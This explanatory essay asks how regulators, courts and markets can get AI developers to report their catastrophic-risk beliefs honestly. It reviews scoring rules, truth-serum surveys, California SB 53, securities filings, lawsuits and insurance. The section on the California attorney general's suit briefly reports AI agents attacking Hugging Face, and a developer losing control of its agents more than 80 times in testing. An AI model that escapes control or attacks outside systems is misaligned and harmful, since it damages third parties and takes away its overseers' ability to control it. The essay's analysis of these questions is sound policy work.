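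The developer may not need to lie about the break-in, though. Suppose it sees a 30 percent chance of such a break-in and thinks one in three would lead to catastrophe, for a total risk of 10 percent. It can report the 30 percent honestly but claim that only one break-in in thirty would lead to catastrophe, which reduces its stated total to 1 percent. A year of results would barely test that claim. Developers also often learn of incidents before anyone else, and scoring them on incidents gives them another reason to keep quiet.

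### Forecasting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring can be used without observing an outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question and answer honestly, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

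In a test of the idea, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about the near future, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for coming closest to the actual outcomes, and another for coming closest to the predictions of a panel of proven forecasters. A third group knew that its winners would be drawn at random. On a scale where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the median score was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the random-draw group. Rewarding people for predicting the panel worked about as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcomes, and both worked better than giving no incentive for accuracy. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the panel group did slightly worse than the outcome group.

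However, the participants were predicting the answers of a panel of experts, not each other's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, concludes that the experiment was closer to a different method, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the outcome. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if interested parties had to predict each other's answers.

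Karger and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can fail. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, or do none and answer zero. Both outcomes are stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The researchers rule out the answer of zero by assuming that at least one forecaster always does the research and that the others know this. AI executives facing a costly rule would be harder to keep honest, because a low estimate of catastrophic risk would suit all of them and they could settle on 1 percent without discussing it.

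Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using evidence that others lack. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 percent. Large teams don't help when the evidence is an unpublished test result held by only one lab.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range dangers, with top forecasters as the participants. That use seems more promising because regulators could show independent forecasters the labs' evidence instead of relying on the labs' own estimates.

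### A truth serum for employees

In the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method described in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers score highly if they prove more common than respondents collectively predicted. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

Suppose a survey asks employees of every frontier developer whether the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. They predict on average that 20 percent will say yes, and 30 percent do. Each answer scores the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so a yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and a no scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.

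Honest answers score better because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. A worried employee expects more of her colleagues to be worried than an unworried employee does, so she expects the group to underestimate the number of yes answers, even if she thinks her view is in the minority.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people which items they recognised, including some invented items that exposed false claims. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the method improved honesty in online surveys.

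The serum works best with many respondents, so it suits thousands of employees better than half a dozen chief executives. But employees may also own shares that would lose value if the survey led to a strict rule, and a small prize wouldn't make up for that loss. An anonymous survey with no regulatory consequences would probably get more honest answers, but it would be less useful to a regulator.

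### When the forecast makes the decision

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy may still lie if the forecast determines what happens. Suppose a regulator will adopt whichever of two safety rules is forecast to have the lower chance of a serious incident, and the forecaster believes that chance is 50 percent under rule A and 80 percent under rule B. The regulator can score only the forecast for the rule it adopts, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other.

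If she is honest, the regulator adopts A, and she expects a Brier score of 0.25. If she claims that the chance under A is 90 percent, the regulator adopts B. Her forecast for B is honest, and because an 80 percent chance is easier to predict than a coin toss, she expects a better score, 0.16. The public gets the more dangerous rule, and nobody tests her false claim about A because the regulator didn't adopt it.

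In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that forecasters can have this incentive when a decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast. Yiling Chen and colleagues found a remedy in 2011. The decision-maker chooses partly at random, so that every option has some chance, and gives extra weight to scores for options unlikely to be chosen. If the regulator went against the forecast 5 percent of the time and multiplied those scores by 20, the forecaster's lie would worsen her expected total score by 0.16.

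One time in twenty, a regulator using this method would have to adopt the rule it considered more dangerous. Governments are unlikely to do that when the danger is a catastrophe. The method also removes only the forecaster's incentive to lie for a better score. A company that would save $100 million under rule B still has a reason to lie unless the penalty is large enough.

### California's ban on false statements

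Legislators can also punish dishonest statements directly. California's SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The act exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*).

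A statement qualifies only if it is both reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company says the risk is 1 percent, as some independent experts do, but its executives privately believe it is 10 percent. The figure might be reasonable, but the executives didn't offer it in good faith. To prove this, the state would need evidence of that belief, such as a memo or a witness. If the company said only that it took safety seriously, the state would have little to disprove.

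The ban in *California SB 53* (2025) covers only some dangers. Besides setting casualty and damage thresholds, the law requires the harm to involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A false statement about a disaster caused some other way might not be covered.

The attorney general can enforce civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large frontier developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Legislators originally proposed a maximum of $10 million, and the California Assembly's analysis lists the reduction and the good-faith exemption among the bill's amendments. The penalty applies only to large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers.

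A single $1 million fine wouldn't deter a lie worth $100 million. A court could count each misleading statement as a separate violation, but the state would have to prove 100 violations for the fines to match the gain. The fine matters more if a finding of dishonesty also drives away customers or strengthens other lawsuits against the company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required. California's ban is broader because it isn't limited to required documents, but New York's expressly covered omissions. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later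 ones.

Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether the law's ban on false statements might lead developers to say less about catastrophe. One pointed out that developers already had reasons to avoid the subject. Another thought the ban would do more good than harm as long as the law also made developers publish enough detail. The law does require large developers to publish frameworks and risk assessments, but they can redact trade secrets and information that would weaken cybersecurity. They submit summaries of internal risks to the state in confidence, so outsiders can't compare those summaries with what the companies say in public.

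California doesn't appear to have penalised anyone under the ban yet. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly.

### What companies tell investors

Securities law pushes companies to warn about risks. Investors can sue if they lose money because a company concealed a risk, while few people sue over a warning that proves unnecessary. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

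The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of its concern. Anthropic's filled 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but also 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no comparable reason to fear human extinction.

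Lawyers have reason to mention a catastrophe in the filing whether the company thinks its chance is 1 percent or 30 percent, so readers can't infer the company's estimate from a warning that one "could" happen. Such warnings are more useful for checking whether the company is consistent across audiences. A company that told investors its models might develop too quickly for adequate safeguards, as Anthropic did, could hardly tell a legislature that the possibility was science fiction.

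### Warnings as evidence in court

A candid warning can become evidence against the company that gave it. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups cite Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The groups agree with these warnings, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

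Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state thus treats the company's warnings as proof of what it knew. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

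The attorney general argues that the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments. If the suit succeeds, it could shift some of the safety burden back to OpenAI, but it could also discourage other companies from confiding in regulators. The complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation and sent mostly public material and redacted documents, so withholding information didn't protect the company either.

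OpenAI replied that the California attorney general's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Whether a developer saves money by staying silent about a danger depends on the chance that internal evidence will come out. Suppose an accident does 1,000 in damage. If the developer had publicly warned of the danger, victims who sue have an 80 percent chance of winning, because the warning shows that the accident was foreseeable, and the developer expects to pay 800. If it had said nothing, their chance of winning is 50 percent and it expects to pay 500, unless a memo surfaces showing that it knew. In that case the court awards 2,000, including punitive damages. Silence is therefore cheaper only if the memo has less than a 20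 percent chance of surfacing.

Whistleblower protection makes it more likely that a false statement will be discovered. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. An employee who knew that a public estimate contradicted an internal one could therefore report it. SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. However, amendments removed protection for contractors, which could exclude some of the people who test models.

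### Liability and insurance

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed changing liability law so that AI developers pay for the risks they create. Under strict liability, victims would have to prove only that a developer's system caused the harm, not that the developer was careless. A developer's past warnings would then matter less to their case, so candour would add less to the company's legal risk. The warnings could still matter if a court had to decide whether AI development was dangerous enough for strict liability to apply, but a legislature could settle that question in advance.

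Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic, since nobody can collect after a true catastrophe. If an AI agent did $20 million of damage and a court found that the same conduct had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the court would add $100 million to the award.

This would make developers more careful, but it could make them less honest. If the court used the developer's own estimate of 1 in 1,000, the extra award would be $1 billion. The developer would have a strong reason to write down a lower number, so courts should take the estimate from independent experts where they can.

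Weil also proposes compulsory insurance. An insurer risking its own money has a reason to examine a developer's safeguards, and the developer may have to disclose evidence to get a lower premium. But premiums reveal little about losses that insurers would never pay. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If a policy covers only the first $1 billion of losses, a $2 billion disaster costs the insurer the same as human extinction, so the policy's price depends mainly on the chance of accidents.

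### Which tools reach a belief?

The table ranks the tools by how directly they reach what a party believes. Those at the top are also the hardest to use.

| Tool | What it reaches | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Bets with payment up front | Beliefs | Someone has to set the odds and choose the company's side |
| Brier penalties | Beliefs, if someone can collect | Multibillion-dollar stakes |
| Bayesian truth serum | Beliefs of many employees | Small prizes cannot offset large interests |
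| Reciprocal scoring | Beliefs about what others will forecast | Secret evidence and convenient shared answers |
| Whistleblower protection | Evidence, including evidence of beliefs | Only some workers qualify |
| Lawsuits and insurance | Evidence | Candour can raise what a company pays |
| Bans on false statements | Wording, unless documents reveal more | Low fines and vague language |
| Risk factors in securities filings | Wording | Companies gain by listing every danger |

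Whistleblower protection and a ban on false statements are much more effective together. The state usually needs a witness or a memo to show that a company misstated its belief, and whistleblowers can provide these. But if false statements are legal, an employee who reveals that a company's private estimate differs from its public one may only embarrass the company.
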